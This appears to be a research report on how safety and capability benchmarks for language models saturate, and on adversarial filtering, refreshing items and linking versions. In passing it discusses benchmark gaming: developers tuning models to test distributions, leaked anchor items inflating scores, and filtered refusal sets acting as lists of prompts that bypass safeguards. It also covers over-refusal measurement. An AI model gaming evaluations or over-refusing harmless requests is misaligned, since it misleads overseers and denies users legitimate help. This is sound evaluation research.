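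Ai2 also warns that developers could use item estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. Anyone who publishes a shortened benchmark should therefore state how they chose its items and how precisely it measures the models it is meant to compare.

### Items calibrated on one set of models

Both safety studies limit their item estimates to the models they tested. Spagliardi and colleagues write that the parameters are specific to those models, not intrinsic to the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need their own calibration, and add that a short test's success does not show that its items will stay informative.

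Adaptive tests are particularly prone to losing precision where a stronger new model differs from the models used to calibrate them. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the new model will quickly reach the items that no calibration model passed, and the old parameters do not show which of those items are harder.

The evidence on later models comes from general benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues calibrated on older models and predicted the MMLU scores of models from a three-week period at the turn of 2024 to within 1.9 points on average. They still recommend regular updates, since a rapid rise in ability could make the predictions wrong. Ling and colleagues compared methods on newer models and found average errors of 2.0 points for random subsets, 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks, and 1.7 for their own improved random method. These errors are small, but the methods were predicting the full benchmark's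 score, which can be easy to predict when every new model scores close to the ceiling.

Neither safety study tracked a benchmark over time. Both split their models at random, so the calibration models could be as new as the models held out for testing. Calibrating on older models and testing on newer ones would show how quickly the most discriminating items stop distinguishing the highest-scoring models. Researchers could do this with the response matrices from both studies.

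## Keeping only hard items: adversarial filtering

Once the leading models pass even a benchmark's hardest items, the tester needs new items. Adversarial filtering finds hard ones automatically. The tester gathers a pool of candidate items, runs one or more chosen models on it, and keeps only the items they fail.

Filtering an old benchmark on its own adds no information, so the pool must contain harder items than the benchmark did.

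### SWAG and HellaSwag

The method began as a cure for a different problem. People who write wrong answers for a multiple-choice test leave patterns of style, and a model can use these to find the right answer without understanding the question. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, therefore had a language model write the wrong answers and let classifiers choose among them. Each of SWAG's 113,000 questions gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. The language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each caption, and the filter worked as follows:

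1. Give each caption a starting set of wrong endings from its candidates.
2. Split the captions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the second part, swap two wrong endings per caption that the classifier spotted for candidates that it finds more convincing.
5. Return to step 2 with a new split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

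The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and common words, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed faulty endings. People answered 88% of the questions correctly, while the best models scored below 60%.

BERT, a language model that Google released later the same year, soon scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how. BERT still scored 74.8% without the start of the caption, so it could usually find the answer without the question. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. The researchers then ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, but its accuracy on SWAG's generated endings levelled off at about 75%, far above chance. The old generator had not written enough endings that BERT misclassified as real, so a better filter alone could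 not make the dataset hard again.

HellaSwag therefore used BERT as the filter, along with a stronger generator, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on it, while the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%.

### AFLite step by step

SWAG's method needs a generator that can supply wrong answers, and it retrains the classifier in every round. AFLite, a lighter version, filters finished items instead. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for a set of sentences with a blank that one of two nouns or names must fill. With their settings, the steps are:

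1. Train a language model on 6,000 of the 53,000 items, then discard those 6,000.
2. Use that model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Draw 10,000 items at random, train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the embedding, and apply it to all the other items. Do this 64 times with different draws.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were right.
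5. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 items reach that threshold or too few remain to train on.

In the first round, each item falls outside the training sample about 50 times in 64. It becomes a candidate for removal if the classifiers predict its answer correctly in about 38 of those 50 cases. Removing 500 items a round, AFLite takes about 70 rounds to cut 47,000 items to 12,282. For example, it removed a sentence about a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. The classifiers could apparently match the positive word "exciting" to the object the monkey loved.

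The random splits ensure that no classifier scores an item it was trained on. The repeated rounds matter because removing the most predictable items can expose patterns that were too weak to notice before. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the full dataset and 62.6% after AFLite. When they instead removed the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a set of the same size. A weaker filter, which used embeddings from an older system, also left an easier set, on which RoBERTa scored 78.9%.

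None of these sets stayed hard for long. On WinoGrande, people scored 94.0% and the best model of 2019 scored 79.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a later system reached 91.2%, but that commonsense reasoning had made little progress. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5% for GPT-4, a 2023 model that was shown only a few examples first. Models released in 2026 are far stronger, so these sets are now of little use for comparing leading models. They can still be useful for weaker ones, as when Hofmann and colleagues used HellaSwag to track models during training.

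### Writing items until the model fails

Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in SNLI, gets its hard items from human writers instead of filtering a pool. A writer proposes an item, sees at once whether a model gets it right, and has an incentive to write one that it gets wrong. The collection ran in three rounds, using BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each round, the organisers retrained the model on the items collected so far. Dynabench, a later platform, made this kind of collection continuous.

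Writers can invent difficulties that no existing pool contains, but they cost more than an algorithm and tend to concentrate on the weaknesses of the model they are writing against. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of models that had not trained on Adversarial NLI. About half of them performed at chance on the first round's items, and nearly all did on the later two. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the rounds written against it, so its low score partly reflects how the writers chose the items.

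### Selection error

A model can fail an item by chance, and a filter that keeps every item failed in a single run will also keep the items failed by chance. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 items at random 5% of the time. One run will produce about 50 failures. The model scored 0% on this "hard" set, but on a second run it will pass about 95% of the set, as it would with any other 50 items from the pool.

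Most pools also contain some hard items. The table is for a hypothetical pool with 20 items that the model fails 80% of the time and 980 that it fails 3% of the time.

| Rule for keeping an item | Hard items kept | Easy items kept | Failures on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in a single run | 16 | 29 | 30% |
| Failed at least once in four runs | 20 | 112 | 15% |
| Failed at least three times in four runs | 16 | 0.1 | 80% |

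If one failure is enough to keep an item, more runs make the filtered set worse, because every run adds items that failed by chance. More runs help when the tester keeps only items that fail repeatedly. Whatever the rule, the published score should come from a new run rather than the runs used to select the items.

Repeating a prompt does not show whether the result depends on irrelevant details of that prompt, which are another source of chance. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is agreement between runs of one prompt, from perturbation stability, which is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in such details. For example, a model may fail one wording of a request every time and pass a trivial rewording.

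*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how much such details matter. It tested 15 models on 2,365 science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, option order and number of worked examples. For every model, item difficulty measured in a single configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65, so at least 35% of the variance between items was noise from the configuration. On three other benchmarks, averaging over all 32 configurations usually raised the reliability to 0.91 or more. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, averaging over four configurations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to about 0.88, a more realistic goal for a tester with a limited budget.

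An item that one model fails in every run and every wording may still expose only a quirk of that model. The tester can detect this by filtering with several models, preferably from different developers, and keeping the items that more than one fails.

### Unfair rankings

To measure how filtering changes a ranking, Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to remove only test items and used each of 18 models in turn as the filter on four datasets. They then ranked separately trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set. Except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, almost every model dropped several places when its own base model had done the filtering, and none rose. Because the training was separate, bad luck in one run can't explain the drops, so models that share a base evidently share weaknesses.

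The ranking was also unstable among models that had played no part in the filtering. On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. Phang and colleagues suggest that scores so close to chance will reorder at random. The instability may therefore not come from bias in the filter, but a tester still can't use the filtered set to rank models. In item response theory terms, the remaining items carried little information because they were either far too hard for the models or poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones.

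HellaSwag is a partial counterexample, because BERT-Large scored highest on it even though it was the model used to filter the items. Zellers and colleagues concluded that items chosen to be hard for BERT were also hard for every other model. But the filtering may still have lowered BERT-Large's score without erasing its lead.

Phang and colleagues propose filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting items according to which filters selected them. Both take more compute. They also advise against measuring the new set's difficulty with the models used to filter it. For a safety leaderboard, this would mean flagging the scores of the filter models and probably those of their close relatives. A developer that filters a benchmark only with rivals' models gives its own models an advantage, even if unintentionally.

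### Wrong labels and missing coverage

An item with a wrong label looks hard because a good model keeps failing it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong labels and a model gives the correct answer 95% of the time. In one run, it will fail about 49 of the 980 sound items and 19 of the 20 mislabelled ones. Wrong labels make up 2% of the pool but 28% of the items the filter keeps. If the tester then requires three failures in four runs, nearly all the sound items that failed by accident drop out and the mislabelled ones stay, so almost everything left is mislabelled. Requiring repeated failures reduces selection error but increases the share of wrong labels, so a person has to read the items the filter keeps.

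The language datasets show the same tendency. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters on SNLI and MNLI kept test items on which the five people who labelled each item agreed less. On SNLI, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite. Some of the remaining items may be legitimately difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled.

Human checking can repair much of the damage. At first, people answered only 60% of HellaSwag's video-caption questions correctly, because the filter had selected wrong endings that were plausible. Workers replaced those endings over several rounds, and human accuracy rose to 94%. For items on which people really disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more opinions and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of answers.

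Filtering also changes what a benchmark covers. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in 2021 that a set selected against a model may no longer represent the original task, since whole kinds of item can vanish once the filter model handles them. WinoGrande's writers produced sentences in pairs, in which changing one word changes the right answer, so that word associations would not help, but AFLite often removed one of the pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining items have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly over half.

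### Filtering harmful requests

AFLite doesn't work on a set of only harmful requests. Refusal is the right response to every item, so a classifier that always predicts refusal is always right, and every item looks predictable. If the set also included harmless prompts, the classifier could learn to tell the two apart, and AFLite could remove the obvious cases. The remaining harmful prompts would sound innocent and the remaining harmless ones would sound dangerous. They would test judgement well but would not be representative of what users ask.

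Safety testers can instead keep the prompts that models handle wrongly. OR-Bench-Hard does this for over-refusal by keeping harmless prompts that strong models tended to refuse. Mislabeled prompts are a serious problem here. If a prompt labeled harmless is actually harmful, careful models will refuse it, and the filter will keep it as evidence that they are too cautious. In a benchmark of harmful requests, the filter will keep harmless ones that were mislabeled, because models answer them, and those answers will count as evidence that the models are unsafe.

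Filtering by failure also ignores severity. Copyright requests are a quarter of HarmBench's items. If models granted half of them and a tenth of the others, copyright would make up about 63% of the filtered set. Weapons requests, which models probably refuse most reliably, would largely disappear, and the benchmark could no longer detect a new model that grants them. A tester can avoid this by filtering within each category of harm and keeping the easy but serious items as a separate check.

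A filtered refusal set is also a list of prompts that get past current safeguards. Publishing it helps attackers and lets developers train their models to refuse those exact prompts. In a dangerous-capability benchmark, filtering will keep the broken tasks that nobody can complete.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind used a mild form of filtering for *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test released in November 2026. The team wanted questions that people find easy but models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, failed it at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. This gave 321 starting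 questions. The finished test has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the prompts are private.

Using filter models from three developers reduces the fairness problem, but the filter is lenient because a question qualifies with just one failure in 20 attempts. If all five models failed a question at random 5% of the time, it would still have a 64% chance of qualifying. Unsurprisingly, the best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try.

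Kelly and colleagues got a wider spread of scores by changing the scoring. Under their main measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct responses. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough for each question, all five scored 100%.

If a model that is right 97% of the time failed at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The leading models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all models, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Differences in the score therefore probably depend heavily on how well models read images.

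### How much signal stricter scoring recovers

Requiring a model to pass an item in every run makes gaps between models look larger, but most of the added signal may come from the extra runs. Suppose 99% of one model's responses and 97% of another's pass on a 400-item benchmark, and failures are random. The table compares three ways of scoring the two models.

| Scoring | Scores | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
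|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 99% and 97% | 2 points | 2.0 |
| Average of four runs | 99% and 97% | 2 points | 4.0 |
| Correct in all four runs | 96% and 89% | 7.5 points | 4.0 |

The strict rule nearly quadruples both the gap between these two models and the error on that gap, so it separates them no better than the plain average of the same four runs. It adds information when models differ in how their failures are spread across items. A model that always fails the same 3% of items scores 97% under either rule, while a model with a 3% chance of failing each item scores 97% on the plain average but 89% under the strict rule.

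Strict scoring, which counts only the questions a model answers correctly in every run, can change how models compare. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes seen by satellite, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 86.9% over three runs of 226 questions and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 83.9%. Under strict scoring they scored 81.0% and 81.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost its lead because its answers varied more. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), strict scoring revealed a difference between two models whose first-run scores on 25 solvable problems were too close to separate. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 that consistently.

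Judge errors accumulate under the strict rule. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of safe responses at random, a model that never gives an unsafe response will still fail about 15% of families that require 16 passes. Testers who use consistency scoring should therefore have people check the failures, which are few when a model scores near the ceiling.

Consistency is worth measuring separately in refusal tests, because a user who is refused can ask again. A model that refuses a request 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 78% chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts. For dangerous capabilities, it is more cautious to count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. Requiring success every time would lower the score and make the model look safer, even though an attacker may need only one success.

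## Replacing items over time while keeping scores comparable

Filtering makes a benchmark harder only once, and models then catch up with the filtered set, as they did with HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A dynamic benchmark continually gets new or replacement items, which can keep restoring its signal. But every replacement also changes the test, so 90% on this year's version isn't comparable to 90% on last year's unless the tester links the two versions.

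### Four ways to refresh a benchmark

Dynabench makes Adversarial NLI's process continuous: people write items meant to defeat the current model, other people check the labels of the items that succeed, and a stronger model trained on the results replaces the old one. This keeps the items' difficulty close to the level of current models, but as in Adversarial NLI, the items can be hardest for whichever model the writers worked against.

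LiveBench replaces items on a schedule, drawing new questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. Each question has an objective answer, so no language model has to judge the responses. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), about a sixth of the questions change every month, and the whole test turns over in roughly six months. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the updates as weekly and says the newest questions stay private. Fresh questions are hard to memorise, but they do not necessarily separate the best models, which were almost tied on LiveBench when Akhtar and colleagues examined it.

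A tester can also write a large bank of items at the start, keep it secret, and use a different subset for each release, so that one round of writing supplies several years of tests. However, secrecy did not visibly slow saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' small sample, and the developer of a hosted model receives every prompt the tester sends to the model. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend combining stable anchor items with refreshed hidden ones and dating each release, but they warn that hidden items make a benchmark harder for outsiders to audit.

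The fourth design has language models write the new items, usually from an outside source. *SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, 2025) bases safety questions on recent news events. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests generating security tasks from databases of software vulnerabilities. It compares a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things.

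### What refreshing did to safety scores

*SSP-Bench* generates its harmful prompts from a database of real AI incidents. A small panel of models answers each batch, and the generator uses the results to focus the next batch on topics that better distinguish between models. The paper compared the generated items with an existing leaderboard on four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Gap between best and worst model, old tests | Gap, generated items |
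|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 14.1 points | 47.7 points |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 points | 32.2 points |
| Avoiding false statements | 50.7 points | 46.5 points |
| Protecting personal data | 42.7 points | 47.3 points |

Refreshing the items greatly widened the gap between models where the old tests were saturated and changed it little elsewhere. On harmful requests, Gemini 3 fell from 93.1% to 55.5% and GPT-4o from 97.3% to 68.0%, while Claude 3.5 stayed at 99.3%. The generated items were easier for false statements and harmless requests, where all 14 models in the main results scored higher than on the old items.

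*SSP-Bench* selects items partly because models disagree on them, which would exaggerate the gaps between those models if they were then evaluated on the same items. To avoid this, it ranks a separate group of models. The chosen items separated 94% of model pairs by more than one point, while random selections from the generated pool separated 85%, so most of the separation came from the new prompts rather than from how they were selected.

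The old and new safety rankings had almost no correlation (Kendall's τ = −0.02). The old leaderboard averaged seven tests of refusal with two tests of whether the model's output contained harmful language. A ranking based on the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67 with the new one. Before interpreting a change in ranking after a refresh, for example as a sign of leaked prompts, a tester should check that both versions measure the same thing.

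*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote the prompts of AIR-Bench 2024 and added 21 risk categories drawn from recent regulation. It ran the same 14 models on both versions in English with the same judge, so a change in models cannot explain the difference in scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.06 on average, with the largest falls for DeepSeek V3.2 (from 0.69 to 0.49) and Kimi K2 (from 0.81 to 0.62). The top two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 on both versions. Filters in their providers' interfaces blocked every new prompt before it reached the model, so the refresh added no information about how these two models behave.

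Replacing only some of the items can also spread models' scores further apart. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, replaced the worst items in two safety benchmarks for models that read images. In SafeBench, the average distance of a model's score from the mean rose from 8.3 points to 8.5 when they replaced 20% of the items, and to 10.6 when they replaced half. In MLLMGuard, it rose from 6.7 to 9.4 and 11.2 for the same proportions. They chose replacements partly by how much a random group of models disagreed on them, so the gain might be smaller for models outside that group.

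### What repeated rounds can guarantee

Loops like Dynabench's also serve to improve models, since developers train on the items that defeated the previous model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far such improvement can go. In their idealised version, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier whose error rate on the current data is at most ε.
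2. Annotators find all the cases that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organiser mixes the original data and the errors of every classifier so far in equal parts, and this mixture becomes the data for the next round.

At the end, the classifiers decide each case by majority vote. If ε were zero, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so three classifiers would be enough to outvote every error.

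When ε is positive, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε², if the original data resemble the full range of cases. The first classifier's errors make up half of the second round's data. The second classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of that data, so it repeats at most a fraction 2ε of the first one's errors, and both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are, so its error is at most 11ε², or 0.11% when ε is 1%.

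More rounds may not help, because each earlier set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture. By the twentieth round, the mixture has 20 parts of 5% each. A classifier with a 5% error rate could then fail every case in one part, losing everything gained from an earlier round. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds from three up, the error can stay at or above ε²/8.

That result describes a worst case, so they also simulated the process 100 times on a set of images and 50 times on SNLI, the set of sentence pairs. In both, the error levelled off above zero even though the data allowed a perfect classifier. A nested design, which runs three loops of three rounds and combines their results, lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³, but it requires nine rounds of annotation, each depending on the one before.

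If the share of randomly labelled cases is larger than ε, they soon make up a substantial part of the benchmark, because no classifier can learn them and annotators keep reporting them as errors. A refusal benchmark that collects whatever the latest models get "wrong" could similarly fill up with prompts on which reasonable people disagree.

Success in the theory means that models improve, so a tester who only wants to compare models can run more than three rounds. But the forgetting still matters, because a version made up only of the newest failures would not show whether a model had started granting requests that older models refused. Each version should therefore keep some old items.

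### Hiding the items and hiding their source

*Design*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on AI measurement, treats testing as a game in which the tester commits to a procedure and the developer then builds the model that will score best under it. The chapter distinguishes the ability the tester cares about, the distribution of tasks used to sample it, and the set of items in a particular test. A developer who can see those items has no reason to work on anything else.

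Published scores reveal a little about a test set even when the set is hidden. A developer could submit hundreds of slightly different models and keep whichever changes raise the score. The Ladder algorithm limits this by publishing a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating that best score.

Replacing the items means that leaked old ones no longer help developers, but the new items usually come from the same distribution, which developers can learn. Suppose a refusal benchmark gets new prompts every month, all single messages in English. A developer could train a model to refuse that kind of prompt and score well indefinitely without seeing a test item. The model might still comply with harmful requests in Bengali or after a long conversation. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends that testers keep correcting the distribution, using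 incident reports and audits to find what the benchmark has missed.

Telling apart two models whose scores differ by Δ takes about 4σ²/Δ² items, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result, so halving the gap quadruples the items needed. But if developers see the items after each round, they also learn the distribution faster from a larger test. The chapter derives a formula for the best number of items, which should not be taken literally. For 2,000 possible tasks, a σ of 0.5 and a 5% correction each round, it gives about five items, far too few to compare good models. The formula gives equal weight to a unit of score variance and a unit of the developer's room for exploitation, but a real tester would have to choose those weights.

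The chapter also suggests publishing a practice benchmark while keeping the real one secret. If a model does much worse on the secret test than its practice score predicts, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice items. Making that prediction requires knowing how scores on the two tests correspond.

### Why a score of 80% may be better than 96%

Suppose last year's best model scored 96% on a refusal benchmark, and this year's best scores 80% on the refreshed version. The drop could come from harder items, a less safe model, a different judge, or some combination of these.

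The simplest check is to run last year's model on the new version, as *AIR-BENCH Live* did with its 14 models. If the older model also scores about 80%, harder items explain the fall in scores. Open-weight models are particularly useful for this because a saved copy will respond the same way years later, apart from random variation, whereas providers often change or withdraw hosted models.

Ratings that only compare models with one another do not keep scores comparable over time. *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes questions that most mainstream models can pass, and ranks 57 models on Chinese safety prompts using Elo ratings, which rise or fall with each win or loss against another model. If every model became equally safer, the ratings would not change, so a model could be rated 82 in two releases while behaving quite differently in each.

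### Linking two versions with anchor items

When the old models are no longer available, anchor items can link the versions. These are items that the tester keeps unchanged in both. The procedure uses the item response model from earlier:

1. Fit the old version's results, with the average ability of the old cohort set to 0.
2. Fit the new version's results separately, with the average of the new cohort set to 0.
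3. For each anchor, subtract its new difficulty from its old one, and average the differences.
4. Add this average to every ability from the new fit.

The invented example below has five anchors. The last two columns show what would happen if anchor 5 had leaked into the new models' training data.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Difference | New difficulty after leak | Difference after leak |
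|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 3.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 1.5 |

Without the leak, the anchors look one unit easier in the new fit. Their wording hasn't changed, so the new cohort must be about one unit stricter on average. If this year's best model has an ability of 1.7 in the new fit, its ability on the old scale is 2.7.

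If every item has a discrimination of 2 and the old version had the same mix of difficulties as the anchors, last year's best model, with 96%, had an ability of 2.4. On the same assumptions, this year's best, at 2.7, would have scored about 98% on the old version. It is slightly stricter than last year's best, and the top score fell to 80% only because the new items are harder. Another new model, at 1.1 in the new fit, comes to 2.1 on the old scale and would have scored about 94%, so it is less strict than last year's best.

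The example only adds a constant because the two scales have nearly the same unit. If the anchors' difficulties are more spread out in one fit than the other, the tester should first multiply the new abilities by the ratio of the old spread to the new one. Here the ratio is 0.96, and using it would put this year's best at 2.6 instead of 2.7.

### When an anchor leaks

If anchor 5 leaked into the new models' training data and they learned to refuse it, it looks much easier than it should. The average difference rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so every new model's score is half a unit too high. The model whose true ability on the old scale is 2.1, below last year's best, now appears at 2.6, and a decline in safety looks like an improvement.

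In this example, the leak is easy to spot because four differences lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and the fifth is 3.4. Dropping anchor 5 brings the average back to about 1.0, and using the median of all five gives 1.1. If all the anchors had leaked to a similar degree, their differences would be similar and comparing them would not reveal the error. Anchors are especially vulnerable to leaks because they stay in use longest, so they should be the most closely guarded items in the benchmark.

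A real link needs far more than five anchors. If each difference has a typical error of 0.5, the average of five has an error of about 0.22 and the average of 25 has an error of about 0.10. The anchors should also cover the same harms as the full test. If they all concern violence and developers have improved only how their models handle violence, the link will overstate progress on fraud.

Saturation makes anchors harder to choose because the leading models pass nearly all the old items. The tester must keep weaker models in the cohort to estimate the anchors' difficulties, and keep enough hard items in both versions to place the leading models on the same scale.

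Frequent replacement also requires linking versions in a chain. If a benchmark replaces a sixth of its items every month, consecutive versions share five-sixths of their items, but versions six months apart may share none. To compare those versions, the tester has to add up six monthly shifts. If each shift has an independent error of 0.1, their sum has an error of about 0.24.

Predicting a new item's difficulty from its text could allow items to be replaced without anchor items. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* correlations of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading questions, which leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained. The method remains untested on open-ended or interactive tasks, and the roadmap explicitly excludes safety evaluation.

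### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faces this problem on a larger scale, because few benchmarks stay useful for long enough to cover several years of models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind its capabilities index. They treat a whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats an item, with a difficulty D and a slope α, and give each model a single capability C. The expected score is

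score = σ(α(C − D))

Models tested on more than one benchmark let us put those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 60% on a new one. The log-odds of these scores are 2.2 and 0.4, so if both slopes are 1, the new benchmark is about 1.8 units harder. A later model tested only on the new benchmark can then go on the same scale as an earlier model tested only on the old one. As a benchmark saturates, its scores give less information about the best models, and harder benchmarks can replace it while scores stay comparable.

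The index assumes that one number describes a model reasonably well. This is a fair approximation for capabilities, since models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too, but it would fail badly for safety. Strict models tend to be over-cautious, so a single scale would have to treat either excessive caution or excessive compliance as safe. Dangerous-capability tests would not fit on that scale either, since their scores rise with general ability.

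A safety version would therefore need separate scales, at least for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, truthfulness and each dangerous capability. The benchmarks on each scale would need enough models in common, including some that behave badly, because models that score at the ceiling of both tests can't be used to measure how much harder one is than the other. The benchmarks would also need to use the same judge, or have both judges score some of the same responses to measure the difference. A bare model and a product with filters would need separate entries. Otherwise, a provider that added a filter would appear to have trained a much safer model.

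### The cost of upkeep

Writing new items has become cheap. Zhu, Tian and colleagues' system built a 4,000-item benchmark in about a week and spent $1.34 on calls to a commercial model, not counting the cost of the 16 graphics processors it ran on. Checking the items is harder to automate. *ArenaBencher* (2025), which rewrites existing items to make them harder, raised the rate of harmful responses on a set of harmful requests, but it also includes an example of a failed rewrite. A rewritten item can become harder because it is ambiguous, or it can stop being harmful at all. *SSP-Bench* had two people check 200 of its harmful prompts, and both agreed with the automatic label on 93.5% of them. That is good for generated data, but when models score near the ceiling, even a few wrong labels can outnumber the real failures.

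Safety testers also have fewer natural sources of new material than LiveBench. New mathematics competitions supply questions with known answers, but nobody regularly publishes new requests for help with weapons with expert judgements of the responses. For biological or chemical risks, the reviewers must be specialists who can handle dangerous information.

Maintainers may also lose interest. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 newsletter article, followed up on three Chinese safety benchmarks launched in 2023 and 2024. Two had gone well over a year without an update. The third published quarterly results, but its early 2025 release covered only hallucination, whereas the original had covered a wide range of risks. If a benchmark stops receiving its promised updates, it becomes static, and its users may not notice.

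Changing items makes results harder to reproduce. General benchmarks can reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it. Publishing retired safety items is riskier, because the prompts may still work against models in use and the capability tasks may contain hazardous details. Li and colleagues keep the LiveSecBench questions private, publish the evaluation code, and give developers detailed reports on their own models. Outsiders can therefore check the method but not the items. A maintainer could have a trusted third party store each dated version, with the judge's settings and all the responses, and rerun it when someone disputes a result.

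## Detecting the decline before the headline score misleads

Writing and checking new items takes time, so a maintainer needs a warning while the old items still work. If models are outgrowing the benchmark, the maintainer can use a fitted item response model to predict how quickly the benchmark will lose precision. Leaked items and models that recognise the test are harder to detect, because their effects appear only in the results of new models, and there are never many new models to examine.

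### Forecasting the loss from rising ability

Suppose a refusal benchmark has 400 identical items, each with a discrimination (a) of 1.5 and a difficulty (b) of 0. The information formula gives these results as models improve.

| Ability (θ) | Expected score | Expected failures | Information as a share of its peak | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 200 | 100% | 0.07 |
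| 1 | 81.8% | 73 | 60% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 19 | 18% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 4 | 4% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1 | 1% | 0.67 |

A benchmark loses much of its information while its score still looks healthy. As the score rises from 82% to 95%, the information falls from 60% of its peak to 18%, and at a score of 99% only 4% remains.

We can estimate this decline from a leaderboard score alone, without item response theory. When all the items are identical, the chance of passing each one equals the score, s, and the share of peak information is 4s(1 − s).

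Estimating each item's parameters helps only when the items differ. A model with an ability of 2 scores about 95% on each of the three benchmarks below, and every working item has a discrimination of 1.5.

| Items in the benchmark | Score at θ = 2 | Standard error at θ = 2 | Standard error at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with difficulty 0 | 95.3% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 360 with difficulty −2, 40 with difficulty 2 | 94.8% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
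| 380 that every model passes, 20 mislabelled ones that every model fails | 95.0% | no estimate | no estimate |

The benchmark with 40 hard items is less precise than the uniform one today, but it will be more precise for a model one unit stronger. The benchmark with the wrong labels carries no signal. When discriminations are equal, identical items give the most information at a given score, so the leaderboard calculation gives an upper limit on the information, and the true figure can be anywhere below it.

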